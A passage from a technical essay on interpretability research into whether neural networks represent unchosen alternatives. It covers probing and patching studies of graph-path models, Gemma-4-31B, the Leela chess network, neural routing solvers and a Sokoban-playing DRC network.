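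The idea is to test whether activations from the prompt carry more information about the correct path that the model did not output than about a decoy. Estimating this directly is impractical, because for short paths the activations amount to about 590,000 numbers per prompt. The researchers therefore trained an autoencoder to compress them. Its encoder turns the activations into a vector and replaces that with the nearest of 256 stored vectors. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the stored vector. After training, the number of the stored vector serves as a summary code, Z_H, for the whole prompt. For short paths, a second autoencoder gives each path a code Z_P. The mutual information between the two is

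I(Z_H; Z_P) = Σ p(z_h, z_p) log [ p(z_h, z_p) / (p(z_h) p(z_p)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. The researchers estimated the probabilities by counting how often each pair occurred. If the prompt's code gives no clue to the path's code, the result is zero. For long paths they used the nodes themselves instead of path codes, computing the information about each intermediate node and taking the average.

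They calculated this for the unchosen correct path and for the decoy, using only graphs that the model solved, and divided the first value by the second. Some models had learned to predict only the next token, and others to predict two tokens ahead.

| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
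| Two tokens ahead | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the summary codes carried more information about the unchosen correct path than about the decoy. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret this as branch awareness, meaning the model keeps information about alternatives it doesn't output. The fall from short to long paths is harder to interpret because the two measurements handle paths differently.

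The method deals well with the risk that a probe might solve the task itself. The autoencoder never sees which path is correct, and a code with 256 possible values can hold at most 8 bits, far too few to copy the graph. Using mutual information also avoids a problem with comparing probe errors across targets. If a quantity never varies, a probe can predict it perfectly even though the activations carry no information about it. On artificial data with known mutual information, the method ranked the cases correctly.

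The decoy is an imperfect control. It matches the alternative in length and shares no intermediate nodes with it, but it does not reach the goal, and this difference is present in the prompt. In the example, the alternative 1–3–7–2 requires the pair "7 2" to appear in the list of connections, while no decoy contains a node connected to 2. A model that only marked every node connected to the goal would carry information about the last step of both correct paths but no such information about the decoy. Its ratio could therefore be well above 1 even if it did not represent a second path. This marking would also reveal half the intermediate nodes on a short path but only a quarter on a long one, which fits the lower ratios for long paths. The same pattern would appear if the model represented complete alternatives but represented long ones less well.

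The decoy therefore controls for being a path-like sequence in the prompt but not for being a valid path. This matters because validity can already be determined from the prompt. The elimination problem is less serious here because knowing the chosen path rules out its nodes for both the alternative and the decoy. To address validity, researchers could compress the prompts themselves in the same way and check whether they give similar ratios. They could also use matched pairs of prompts that differ in which of two paths reaches the goal but have the same chosen path.

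Mutual information is also averaged over the whole set of graphs, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't interpret individual prompts. If a model represented one path while reading the prompt and sometimes output the other, the codes would carry information about the unchosen path even though no single run represented both. The results show that training left information related to the alternative in a prominent part of the activations, but not that the model represented two candidates at once.

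### Unchosen branches in Gemma-4-31B

Sion ran into several of these problems while testing Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight language model from Google. Each prompt described a small graph in which actions A and B led along separate branches to different rewards, and the model had to answer with the better action. Three smaller or similar-sized models did little better than chance on the simplest graphs. Gemma got 60 out of 60 right on those and 48 out of 60 on graphs four steps deep.

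Sion first planned to decode the final state of the branch that the model did not choose. Before recording any activations, Sion checked 300 trial graphs and found that this state always corresponded to the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A program that only compared numbers could have identified it, so Sion changed the target to the second state along the unchosen branch, which had six possible labels.

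The probe compares the activation vector z, taken just before the model's answer, with a vector e(c) for each candidate label c:

score(c) = zᵀ U Vᵀ e(c)

Training sets the matrices U and V, and the probe selects the state with the highest score. Sion fixed the probe and the success criterion in advance, then used the test data once. The probe succeeded only if it identified the right state in both of two related graphs with different unchosen branches. Independent random guesses would do this about 2.8% of the time.

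It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice of A or B, but no activations, succeeded on 19.5%. The preregistered hypothesis therefore failed. The baseline's score also shows that the prompt still contained clues to the new target, even though finding the state properly requires following the branch.

Further checks showed that the main probe worked poorly. It could not reliably identify labels that were printed in the prompt, although simple probes could read the model's choice from the activations almost perfectly. The main probe's vectors e(c) came from each label without the graph as context. When Sion replaced them with activations recorded where the model read each label, success on pairs rose to 68.8%.

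Despite the apparently large improvement, the probe did worse than a control that used elimination. Each graph had only two states at the second step, one on each branch, so the control could predict the state on the chosen branch and then pick the other one. It succeeded on 81.8% of pairs. The probe's success was therefore no evidence of information specific to the unchosen branch, and Sion abandoned the planned follow-up test of that design.

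### The matched-pair repair

The new graphs split the unchosen branch into two continuations, X and Y. In one graph of each pair, X leads to the reward and Y is a dead end. In the other, they swap roles. The best action, the text of the chosen branch and the number of times each label appears are the same in both graphs. Sion added states to the dead ends after finding that the answer could be predicted from label counts.

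The main version also controls where the difference appears by placing the first changed token after the labels X and Y. Since later tokens cannot affect activations at earlier positions in this kind of model, the activations at the two labels must be the same in both graphs. Sion confirmed that they were bit-for-bit identical in 1,000 pairs.

This supports a simple proof. Let K(X) and K(Y) be the activations at the two labels and a the model's chosen action. Suppose a decoder g sees only these and the list of candidates. Its inputs are the same in both graphs, so it has to give the same answer. That answer can be right in at most one of them, because the correct continuation switches. With equal numbers of the two graphs,

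accuracy = ½ · [g = X] + ½ · [g = Y] ≤ ½

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Random guessing cannot raise the average either, provided the guesses carry no information about which graph is which. A score reliably above 0.5 would therefore have to draw on the activation vector just before the answer. It could still reflect an encoding of the altered rules, or a calculation backwards from the reward, and not a candidate option.

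Sion also changed the scoring rule before collecting the new activations. The original plan counted a pair as a success if both answers were right and treated 25% as chance, which assumes that the two guesses are independent. A probe that has no information about the right answers but always gives opposite answers within a pair gets both right half the time. In a simulation of this case, the original rule produced a false positive every time. Sion switched to accuracy on individual graphs, with 50% as chance.

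Sion's first attempt was inconclusive because the probe failed a check of whether it worked. The check required the probe to identify the first state on the chosen branch from twelve labels at least 80% of the time, but its accuracy was only 39.9%. With more data and a different layer, accuracy rose to 88.6% on new graphs. The probe then identified the rewarded continuation 75.6% of the time on the chosen branch and 52.1% of the time on the unchosen branch (95% interval 48.0% to 55.7%). If there were no signal on the unchosen branch, a result at least this high would occur about 18% of the time (p = 0.18).

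### Why this null result does not show absence

The interval does not rule out a small signal. Sion did not run a new test with 600 groups of related graphs because it would have had only a 35% chance of detecting the signal if the true accuracy were about 0.52. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance would require roughly three times as many groups.

The two working controls support the probe, but only on the chosen branch. A network may represent the option it takes more strongly, or in a different form, than one it rejects, so a probe that can read the chosen option might miss an unchosen one. In a small subset of 26 groups where label activations also stayed the same on the chosen branch, accuracy on that branch was 0.712. This hints at a difference between chosen and unchosen branches, but Sion selected the subset after seeing the data, and the conditions on the two branches were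 not fully comparable.

Accuracy on the unchosen branch also depended on the order of the prompt, rising to 0.703 when the altered rules came before the labels. A decoder using only the label activations scored 0.445, and the best control without the graph's own pre-answer activations scored 0.517, so the probe needed both sources. The activations evidently contain information about the unchosen continuation for some prompt orders. That information may still be a state feature, such as "X leads to the reward". This comparison also came after the planned analysis.

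Alternatively, the model may have considered the other action but kept little detail about it. To choose between A and B, the model needs to know which branch has the better reward, not which intermediate states lie on the way. It could work out that B leads to a smaller reward than A and discard the route before the position the probe examined. In the earlier graphs, a simple probe could read the difference between the two rewards with about 93% accuracy. That fits this explanation, although a single number for the difference would not count as separate representations of two candidates. The null result therefore shows only that one probing method did not find one detail of the alternative at one position, in graphs where the model chose correctly.

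A stronger null result would need a positive control, such as a small network trained with a second output that has to name the unchosen route from the activations at the junction. Those activations would then have to contain the route, so researchers could check whether their probe finds it and how weak the signal can become before the probe fails. They would also need to change the chosen and unchosen branches in matched ways, under the same ordering, so that any difference between the two could not come from the design.

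The researchers should decide beforehand on the smallest signal that would matter. If an accuracy of 0.55 would count as meaningful, the whole interval has to lie below 0.55, and Sion's upper limit of 0.557 is slightly too high. The search should also cover earlier positions, several layers and other kinds of probe, with fresh data for the final test. Even then, a failure to decode the alternative would be more convincing if edits that should strengthen a losing route also never made the network take it, while the same edits did work in the network trained to represent a losing route.

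## Candidate moves tied to squares in a chess network

Sion looked for the unchosen branch mainly in the vector just before Gemma's answer. But a transformer has a vector at every token position, and it might store each candidate at a different position. A researcher could then tell candidates apart by position and edit one without changing the others.

The way transformers work gives a reason to expect this. A transformer applies the same weights at every position. Suppose a circuit f works out how good a candidate is, and three candidates sit at three positions with activations h₁, h₂ and h₃. A single copy of f then values all three in parallel:

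v₁ = f(h₁), v₂ = f(h₂), v₃ = f(h₃)

If the candidates share one vector h, each layer processes that vector only once. To evaluate all three in the same layer, the network needs three circuits, f₁(h), f₂(h) and f₃(h), one for each candidate. If each circuit has P weights, evaluating n candidates this way takes nP weights. When the candidates have separate positions, the network can use the same P weights for all of them.

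*A quick experiment on LMs' inductive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this argument and credits it to Fabien Roger. It also describes a small test on two older language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each item in a list consisted of an index and a few shuffled digits, and the model had to name the item whose indexed digit was largest, without writing out any reasoning. The model could compute each item's value at that item's tokens if the instructions came before the list, but had to do everything in the last few positions if they came after it. GPT-4-turbo did much better with the instructions first, while GPT-3.5-turbo failed both ways. This supports the argument only weakly, because GPT-4-turbo had nearly as much trouble computing the value of a single item when the instructions came last.

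The argument is about what a network can learn easily, so it suggests where to look for candidates but doesn't show that any are there. It also requires input positions that correspond to candidates. The squares of a chessboard meet this requirement better than the words of a prompt, which often don't correspond to candidates.

### Sixty-four squares as positions

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. Interpretability researchers study the network without the search program. In one forward pass, the network assigns a probability to every legal move. A similar Leela network, playing without search, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs' ratings. The version researchers study is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. Each of the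 64 squares is one token position, and unlike in a language model, every position can use information from every other.

A move involves two squares, the one a piece leaves (its starting square) and the one where it lands (its target square). Leela scores a move from s to t by combining the final activations at both:

score(s → t) = S(h_s) · T(h_t)

Leela applies the small networks S and T in the same way to every square. It then discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities.

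Each of the network's 64 positions starts out describing one square of the current board, including which piece stands there. The network has to add anything it represents about a possible move.

### Looking ahead along one line

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the chess network Leela represents moves it would make later. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The target square of the third move is therefore h4, counting each side's moves separately. The researchers guessed that Leela would store information about that move on h4, because the output step reads moves from their squares.

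The researchers wanted positions that are hard to solve by rules of thumb. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line, and removed any in which a much smaller chess network gave any of the player's correct moves more than a 10% probability. They then kept only the puzzles in which Leela gave each of the player's correct moves at least a 50% probability and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

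For activation patching, the researchers made a corrupted version of each board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. The change had to push Leela's probability for the correct move below 10% but barely affect the smaller network. This favours changes whose importance is clear only to a player who looks ahead. The researchers then ran Leela on the original board, replaced the activations at one square and one layer with those from the corrupted board, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), fell.

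Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from this square, the first move's target square and the corrupted square, the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. The corrupted square mattered most in early layers, and the first move's target square mattered most in late layers. Information about the third move thus seemed to travel to the first move's target square, where Leela's output would use it.

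Each of Leela's layers has 24 attention heads, and each head has its own 64 × 64 table of how strongly one square draws information from another. In the head L12H12, the first move's target square often draws information from the third move's. Jenner and colleagues set that entry to zero and left the other 4,095 alone. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, where a drop of 1.5 would take a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

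The researchers also trained a probe that works in two steps. It takes the first move's target square t₁ from Leela's output and compares the activations there with those at every square y:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

The probe has the same form as Sion's, plus a trained constant c and a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form predicts the third move's starting square from its target square. After layer 12, the first probe predicted the correct target square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

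*Evidence against learned search*, a sceptical reply, requires the network to do what chess players call calculation, which means playing out moves in the mind and evaluating the resulting position. This standard is demanding, and a network could represent candidate moves without meeting it. For our question, the experiments by Jenner and colleagues are limited in a more basic way, because in every puzzle Leela chooses the winning move and the probe reads the continuation of that same line. This is evidence that Leela represents a plan, but not that it represents alternatives, and Jenner and colleagues state that they don't test whether Leela compares different lines.

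### Two lines with similar probabilities

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the method to positions with two rival lines. Leela had to assign a probability of at least 0.3 to each of two first moves, and at least 0.7 to each second and third move in both lines. One line had to be the puzzle's winning line. The two first moves and two third moves had to land on four different squares. Neither line could end in checkmate by the third move, because Leela seems to handle checkmates differently. Of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

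In an illustrative position, White can begin with a knight move to g6, planning rook to h4, or a bishop move to f7, planning queen to e6. Cruz corrupted the board so that both first moves became worse but stayed legal, then patched one square at a time. Patching f7, where the bishop lands, consistently raised the odds of the knight move. Patching e6, where the queen would land later in the bishop line, often raised them too. Patching the squares of the knight line had the same effect on the odds of the bishop move.

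The two results are not equally informative. If the two first moves hold nearly all the probability, then

log odds(knight) ≈ score(knight) − score(bishop)

and anything that lowers the bishop's score by 1 raises the knight's log odds by about 1. Leela reads the bishop's score partly from f7, so damaging f7 in a late layer should help the knight even in a network that never considered the bishop move before the output step. But the output step doesn't read the bishop move from e6. If damage to e6 makes the bishop move less likely, some earlier part of the network must have used information on e6 when it assessed that move.

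L12H12 seems to be one of the parts that do this. Cruz removed single entries from its table and found that the head carried information from the third square to the first within each line. In our example, information would move from e6 to f7 and from h4 to g6, but little would move between f7 and h4. So the network has some way of matching each later move to the first move that prepares it.

This separation does not always hold. Cruz built some positions by hand in which two different first moves each led to checkmate on the third move, a situation absent from the Lichess puzzles. In these positions, L12H12 also connected the third square of one line with the first square of the other. The head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the third move lands on a different square, as in many sacrifices. When all three moves land on different squares, patching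 any single head has only a weak effect.

The evidence for rival lines is also weaker than the evidence for a single line. Cruz plots patching results for four groups, of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, and the effects are smaller than in the single-line experiments. Cruz attributes the smaller effects largely to Leela's probability being split between two moves. The plots also show averages over each group so, as with the monkeys' planned reaches, we can't tell from them how often both third squares mattered in the same puzzle.

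### A candidate or a weak spot?

A less interesting possible explanation for these results is that the activations on e6 mark it as an important square, rather than representing a queen move. A strong player similarly notices at a glance that one corner of the board is tense.

The information at e6 seems to favour one first move in particular. Copying in its corrupted version often shifted the balance from the bishop move to the knight move, even though the corrupted board makes both moves worse. A general warning that something was happening nearby would not readily explain this shift.

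A more specific state feature would also explain the shift, though. Suppose the activations on e6 encode "this square is undefended". Only the bishop move exploits that, so erasing the feature would make the bishop move less probable and the knight move more probable. The activations on e6 would then represent a feature of the board state rather than a candidate move.

A matched pair of boards could separate the two explanations. The e6 square would be undefended on both boards, but on one of them an extra piece would block the queen's path to it. The activations on e6 should change when the path is blocked if they represent the queen move, and stay about the same if they represent the weakness of the square. As in the matched mazes, Leela's output would have to be nearly the same for both boards.

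The probe from the single-line experiments could be used for another test. It takes the first move's target square as an input, so a researcher could run Leela once on a board with two lines and apply the probe twice, first with g6 and then with f7. If the probe output h4 for g6 and e6 for f7, that single run would contain both continuations, each tied to the right first move. The paper does not report this test. Cruz studied the two-line puzzles with patching and by removing attention entries.

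The evidence so far suggests more strongly that Leela represents candidates on the first-move squares than on the third-move squares. By the late layers, the activations on f7 help set the score of a move Leela could make now, and they draw on a possible continuation that supports it. The activations on e6 could be part of how Leela represents that candidate, or could encode a fact about the board that favours it.

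Another drawback of near-even positions is that neither move is clearly an option Leela rejected. Leela is trained to match how often an engine's search visits each move, so its output predicts a whole distribution. If it gives two moves 45% each, both are part of that prediction.

### When two moves share a square

Cruz left out lines that share a target square because patching could not separate them. Such lines are common in chess. Suppose a knight on f3 and a bishop on g3 can both capture on e5. If candidates were stored only on target squares, these two captures would share a vector and their separate places would be gone. Leela can still rank them, because its output step also uses the starting squares:

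score(knight) − score(bishop) = [S(h_f3) − S(h_g3)] · T(h_e5)

The vector on e5 appears in both scores. It might contain two candidates, "capture with the knight" and "capture with the bishop", or a single "capture here" that the starting squares turn into two moves. If it contains two candidates, the network would need some way to separate them within one vector, and it would lose the saving from shared weights for that pair.

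Patching the starting squares does very little, even though one would expect them to be important. Cruz grouped the sacrifice puzzles by how the starting squares related to the other squares in the line, and the patching results hardly differed between the groups. Jenner and colleagues also found that Leela seems to store most of its information about a move on the move's target square, and they don't know why.

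The weak effect of starting squares may come partly from the method, since patching can only reveal information that differs between the two boards. In most puzzles, the knight starts on the same square in the original and corrupted versions, so copying that square's activations from one run to the other may change little. The boards differ in whether the knight's move works, which depends on what happens where it lands. The target square is also a natural place to collect facts about attackers, defenders and later moves. The weak effect therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't represent which piece would move.

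A network may represent a move even when patching that move's square has little effect. When an opponent's reply landed on a square of its own, patching that square had little direct effect, yet Cruz's probes predicted the square of the opponent's first reply with high accuracy. The network may use that information indirectly, or the replies may be too obvious in these puzzles for the corruption to change them.

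Two lines can also share a later move. Suppose the knight move and the bishop move both prepare the same rook move to h4. Patching h4 would then weaken both first moves. If it weakened them equally, the difference between their scores would stay the same, so it would not reveal that the network had two candidates.

Cruz found ten puzzles in which one first move and one reply allow two different checkmates. Both checkmates strengthened the same first-move square, although L12H12 contributed relatively little. The activity on that square could be the same whether the network treats these lines as one candidate or two, so patching the square alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

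### Winning moves that Leela abandons

Clearer cases of unchosen moves come from puzzles that Leela gets wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to Leela to see which move the network would play after a given layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept those layers' rescaling steps, and passed all 64 squares through the usual output step.

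In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using selection rules close to those of Jenner and colleagues. They kept only puzzles where Leela gave each later move of the winning line more than 50% probability once the earlier moves had been played, so it could follow the line after it had started. Sacrifices occurred in 87.3% of the winning lines, and in 68.3% of puzzles Leela played a quiet move instead. A separate output of the network estimates who will win from a given position. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was more favorable after the winning move than after the move Leela chose.

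A move may rank first at one layer without being a candidate, because the output step scores all the legal moves and one of them has to rank first. In one puzzle, the researchers applied the lens to the input, before any square had exchanged information with another, and queen moves ranked highest. This may reflect only a general tendency to move queens. Early layers then favoured captures, layer 9 favoured checks, and layer 12 favoured a rook move, all of which lose. The final output was the correct knight sacrifice. When used to play chess, the input-level readings had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 351, compared with 1,030 for layer 8 and 2,268 for the full network.

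The lens also applies the output step to activations that it normally never receives. In an ordinary forward pass, layer 5 does not select the lens's top-ranked move and pass it to layer 6. To call that move a candidate, we need evidence that the network evaluated it as an action and that the evaluation affected later layers.

There is such evidence for some forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles, the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. They also removed the single L12H12 entry in puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. In 29.9% of these, the winning move then lost first place. In those cases, it had ranked first because the network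 used information about its continuation, which a fixed preference for queens or captures would not explain.

That support can last until the output even when Leela chooses another move. In one puzzle, Leela gave the winning move a final probability of 5.8% and played something else. Without the L12H12 entry, that probability fell to 1.0%. The representation met the three conditions for a candidate option: it was about an action Leela could take, it counted in favour of that action, and it was still active when Leela chose differently. This is better evidence of an unchosen alternative than a near-even position, because Leela clearly preferred another move. It is still uncertain whether the third square holds a move or a weakness.

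It is harder to show that two candidates were present together. If the lens puts a sacrifice first at layer 12 and a quiet move first at the end, the network may have represented both and changed their ranking, or it may have represented only one at a time and replaced the first with the second. Sandmann and colleagues traced the continuation of the winning move but did not trace the quiet move in the same way. They found that 63.4% of forgotten puzzles remained solved until the last feed-forward step (the MLP of the final layer), which processes each square separately. The squares can no longer exchange information at that point, so whatever this step uses to promote the quiet move must already have been on that move's own squares. This suggests that the network represented both moves at once, but the information could be a general preference for safe moves rather than an assessment of this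 one.

### Recovering the abandoned moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected such a preference because late layers gave more weight to the safety of Leela's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats. To test this, they measured how activations at each layer affected Leela's tendency to choose moves that reduce threats. They averaged these effects over ordinary positions to get a steering direction. Steering against it at layer 13, just before the final layer, recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

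Results on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles cast some doubt on whether the winning moves were already stored as candidates before steering. The same steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which the lens had not ranked the winning move first at any layer. Steering makes Leela play less cautiously and sacrifice more often, and the winning move in these puzzles is often a sacrifice. Steering can therefore produce a correct move that was not previously ranked first.

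The higher recovery rate for forgotten puzzles suggests that something useful remains from the earlier success. But the two groups may differ in other ways. The winning move may have had a higher score in the forgotten puzzles, so weaker steering was enough. And a move that never led could still have been a candidate in second or third place throughout. To test whether recovery depends on a stored candidate, researchers could remove the L12H12 entry and steer again. If steering then failed much more often in the forgotten puzzles but hardly more often in the others, the recovered moves would depend on the earlier look-ahead. Researchers would also need to match the two groups by how far the winning move trailed.

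### Routes in which each stop is an option

A chess network with one input position per square does not have one per move. Networks that plan delivery routes come closer to having one input position per available action. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) examines networks for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. The networks build a route one stop at a time. In one of them, called LEHD, each unvisited stop is both an item in the input and an available action. Each of these stops has its own vector, which the network turns directly into a score for going there next.

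This makes the options easy to locate but does not show whether they are candidates. Every unvisited stop has a vector because it is on the map, including stops at the far end that the network may never evaluate for its next move. Calling a stop a candidate requires further evidence, such as a sign that the network is evaluating it as part of a possible route.

Askari and colleagues trained linear probes to predict where LEHD would go several steps later. For each feasible stop i, the probe computes

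sᵢ = W rᵢ + b

where rᵢ is the stop's vector. It then ranks the stops by score. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and each number of steps ahead. The correct answer was the stop that LEHD itself would later choose, whether or not the choice was a good one.

A probe might succeed by always favouring nearby stops, so they also tested it on just the cases where LEHD's next choice was not the nearest unvisited stop. The table gives the accuracy for the fifth of LEHD's six main layers.

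| Test | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 stops, all cases | 95.6% | 86.0% | 58.1% | 32.9% | 22.4% |
| 100 stops, next choice not the nearest | 83.4% | 68.4% | 39.4% | 30.1% | 19.7% |
| 500 stops, all cases | 94.5% | 77.7% | 43.6% | 28.2% | 20.4% |
| 500 stops, next choice not the nearest | 78.2% | 56.2% | 30.3% | 22.5% | 17.4% |

The vectors clearly contain information about LEHD's route beyond the next stop. But the control is incomplete because it covers only the next choice. The stop after that could still be the one nearest to the next stop, and a probe could use this to predict it. More importantly for identifying candidates, the probe's ranking of every stop does not mean that LEHD considered every stop as an option. The probe was trained to rank the chosen future stop first, and the order of the others may reflect little more than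 distance.

In a second experiment, Askari and colleagues took LEHD's second choice at each step, forced the network to go there, and recorded the stops it would have visited afterwards. They then returned to the original step and strengthened the vectors of the stops two to five steps along this unchosen route, using the directions the probes had found. They left the vectors of the two immediate options unchanged. LEHD's preference shifted towards the second choice. Equally large changes in random directions had little effect, as did changes to stops much further along the route.

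This result resembles the effect of the third-move squares in chess, because information about later stops shifts the choice of the next stop towards the one that leads to them. The edited vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the originals (1 would mean the same direction) and were about 6% longer. Changes this moderate make it less likely that the effect came from a highly abnormal state.

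The experiment still does not show that LEHD represented the second route before the edit. The probe direction means roughly "the network will visit this stop soon", and the researchers added it to stops on a route they had worked out themselves. A network that represents only one route could respond in the same way, because going to the second choice next makes more sense if it is nearer to the stops that the edit marks as coming up soon. As with an inserted maze route, researchers would also need to find this kind of activity in the unedited run.

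Askari and colleagues also changed the maps instead of the activations, in cases where the second choice had a probability above 0.20. Moving the later stops of the alternative route closer together shifted LEHD towards that route, but moving them further apart made no meaningful difference. If LEHD were comparing the lengths of the two routes, lengthening the alternative should have shifted it away from that route. The asymmetry fits a network that responds to clusters of stops at least as well as it fits one that represents and compares two complete routes.

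## Candidate routes drawn across the map in a Sokoban network

A chess move can be represented by the square where it ends, but a route across a map covers many squares, and two routes may share some of them. In networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, a route can appear as a trail of active squares on a grid that matches the board. In one level, researchers saw two competing trails in a single run before the network settled on either. It is harder to tell whether each trail is a whole plan or a set of pieces.

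### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves a figure around a walled grid and has to get every box onto a target. The figure pushes a box by walking into it, but cannot pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner is so stuck for good, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network design for such games called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It learns through rewards for good play (reinforcement learning) and has no built-in simulator for trying out moves. The version researchers usually study has three layers. Each layer has a hidden state of 32 channels that persists from one update to the next. Each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board.

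The layers update their hidden states by convolution, which computes a square's new value from the old values on that square and its eight neighbours. The weights, called a kernel, are the same everywhere on the board. Each convolution moves information by at most one square, so a long route takes several updates to form. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move, and each pass through all three is called a tick. The hidden state carries over to the next move, so a route can keep growing as the figure moves.

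*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to read planned routes from a network of this kind. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how the weights of a second, separately trained network build the routes. The second network solves 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels, and 81.3% with six extra steps of computation before it has to move.

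### An arrow on every square

Bush and colleagues looked for two properties of each square. One is the direction in which the figure will next push a box off that square. The other is the direction from which the figure will next arrive there. Each property has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

Their simplest probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw description of that square, then gave both probes a 3 × 3 window. The table shows F1 scores for predicting the direction of box pushes, with activations from the second layer.

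| What the probe reads | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, one square | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Activations, 3 × 3 squares | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The raw-board probes were bound to do badly, because a few squares of the map don't contain enough information to predict where a box will go. Comparing the two activation probes is more informative. Widening the window hardly helped, so the network stores each arrow on the square it belongs to. The one-square probe probably did not compute the route itself, since it had only 160 weights and its input was only 32 numbers.

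The labels came from the figure's later moves, so these scores are about routes the network took. Unchosen routes show up when an early map disagrees with later behaviour. In one level, the first map showed a box going down a short corridor to a target. The box would have fitted, but it would have blocked the corridor, so the figure could not have got behind it for the next push. Over the following ticks, the arrows through the corridor disappeared and a longer route replaced them. In another level, for three ticks the map showed two boxes going to the same target, although one of them could go nowhere else. The other box's arrows then switched to a different target.

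The removal of the corridor route suggests that the arrows depend partly on whether the figure can carry out the pushes. If they only marked squares through which a box could slide, they would be a state feature, and the corridor route would have stayed. However, the network draws routes from boxes to targets even when the researchers remove the figure from the level and nothing can push a box, which gives some support to the state-feature reading.

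When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route during play, the network formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, the network switched to the shortcut in some levels and kept its old route in others. They conjecture that the network marks some routes as complete and stops searching for better ones. If so, the network could fail to represent a shortcut that opens after a route has been marked complete.

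These maps show one route replacing another, but they cannot show two routes leaving the same box at once, because the probe assigns exactly one label to each square. If the activations at a box's square supported both "right" and "down", the map would still have a single arrow there.

### Redirecting the figure

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues steered the network one square at a time, using the vector the probe had learned for each label.

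The researchers built 200 levels in which the figure could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short option. They added the vector for "never" along the short option and the vector for one direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the figure then solved the level the long way. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

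| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Figure's path, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The arrows therefore help cause the figure's behaviour, which the earlier definition of a causally represented plan requires. The researchers marked only the first square of the long option, and the network completed the rest by itself. As in other suppression tests, though, the network may have built the long option only after the edit.

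Bush and colleagues also tested the edits without the "never" marks. Success fell in both kinds of level, but much more for the figure's paths than for the boxes' routes. A single arrow favouring a longer box route can therefore compete with an unsuppressed shorter one, but this doesn't show that the longer route was present before the edit.

### How a route grows, stops and wins

Taufeeque and colleagues found that many of the DRC's channels can be read without a probe. A "box right" channel, for example, has a strong value on each square from which a box will move right. The researchers call 59 of the network's 96 channels path channels: 20 track box movements in one direction, 10 track the figure's movements and 29 combine several directions. Because each direction has its own channels, the network can mark two directions on the same square.

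The researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those values from the current board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. When the researchers edited the box-movement channels to make the Sokoban character take a different action of their choosing, it did so in 86.3% of cases.

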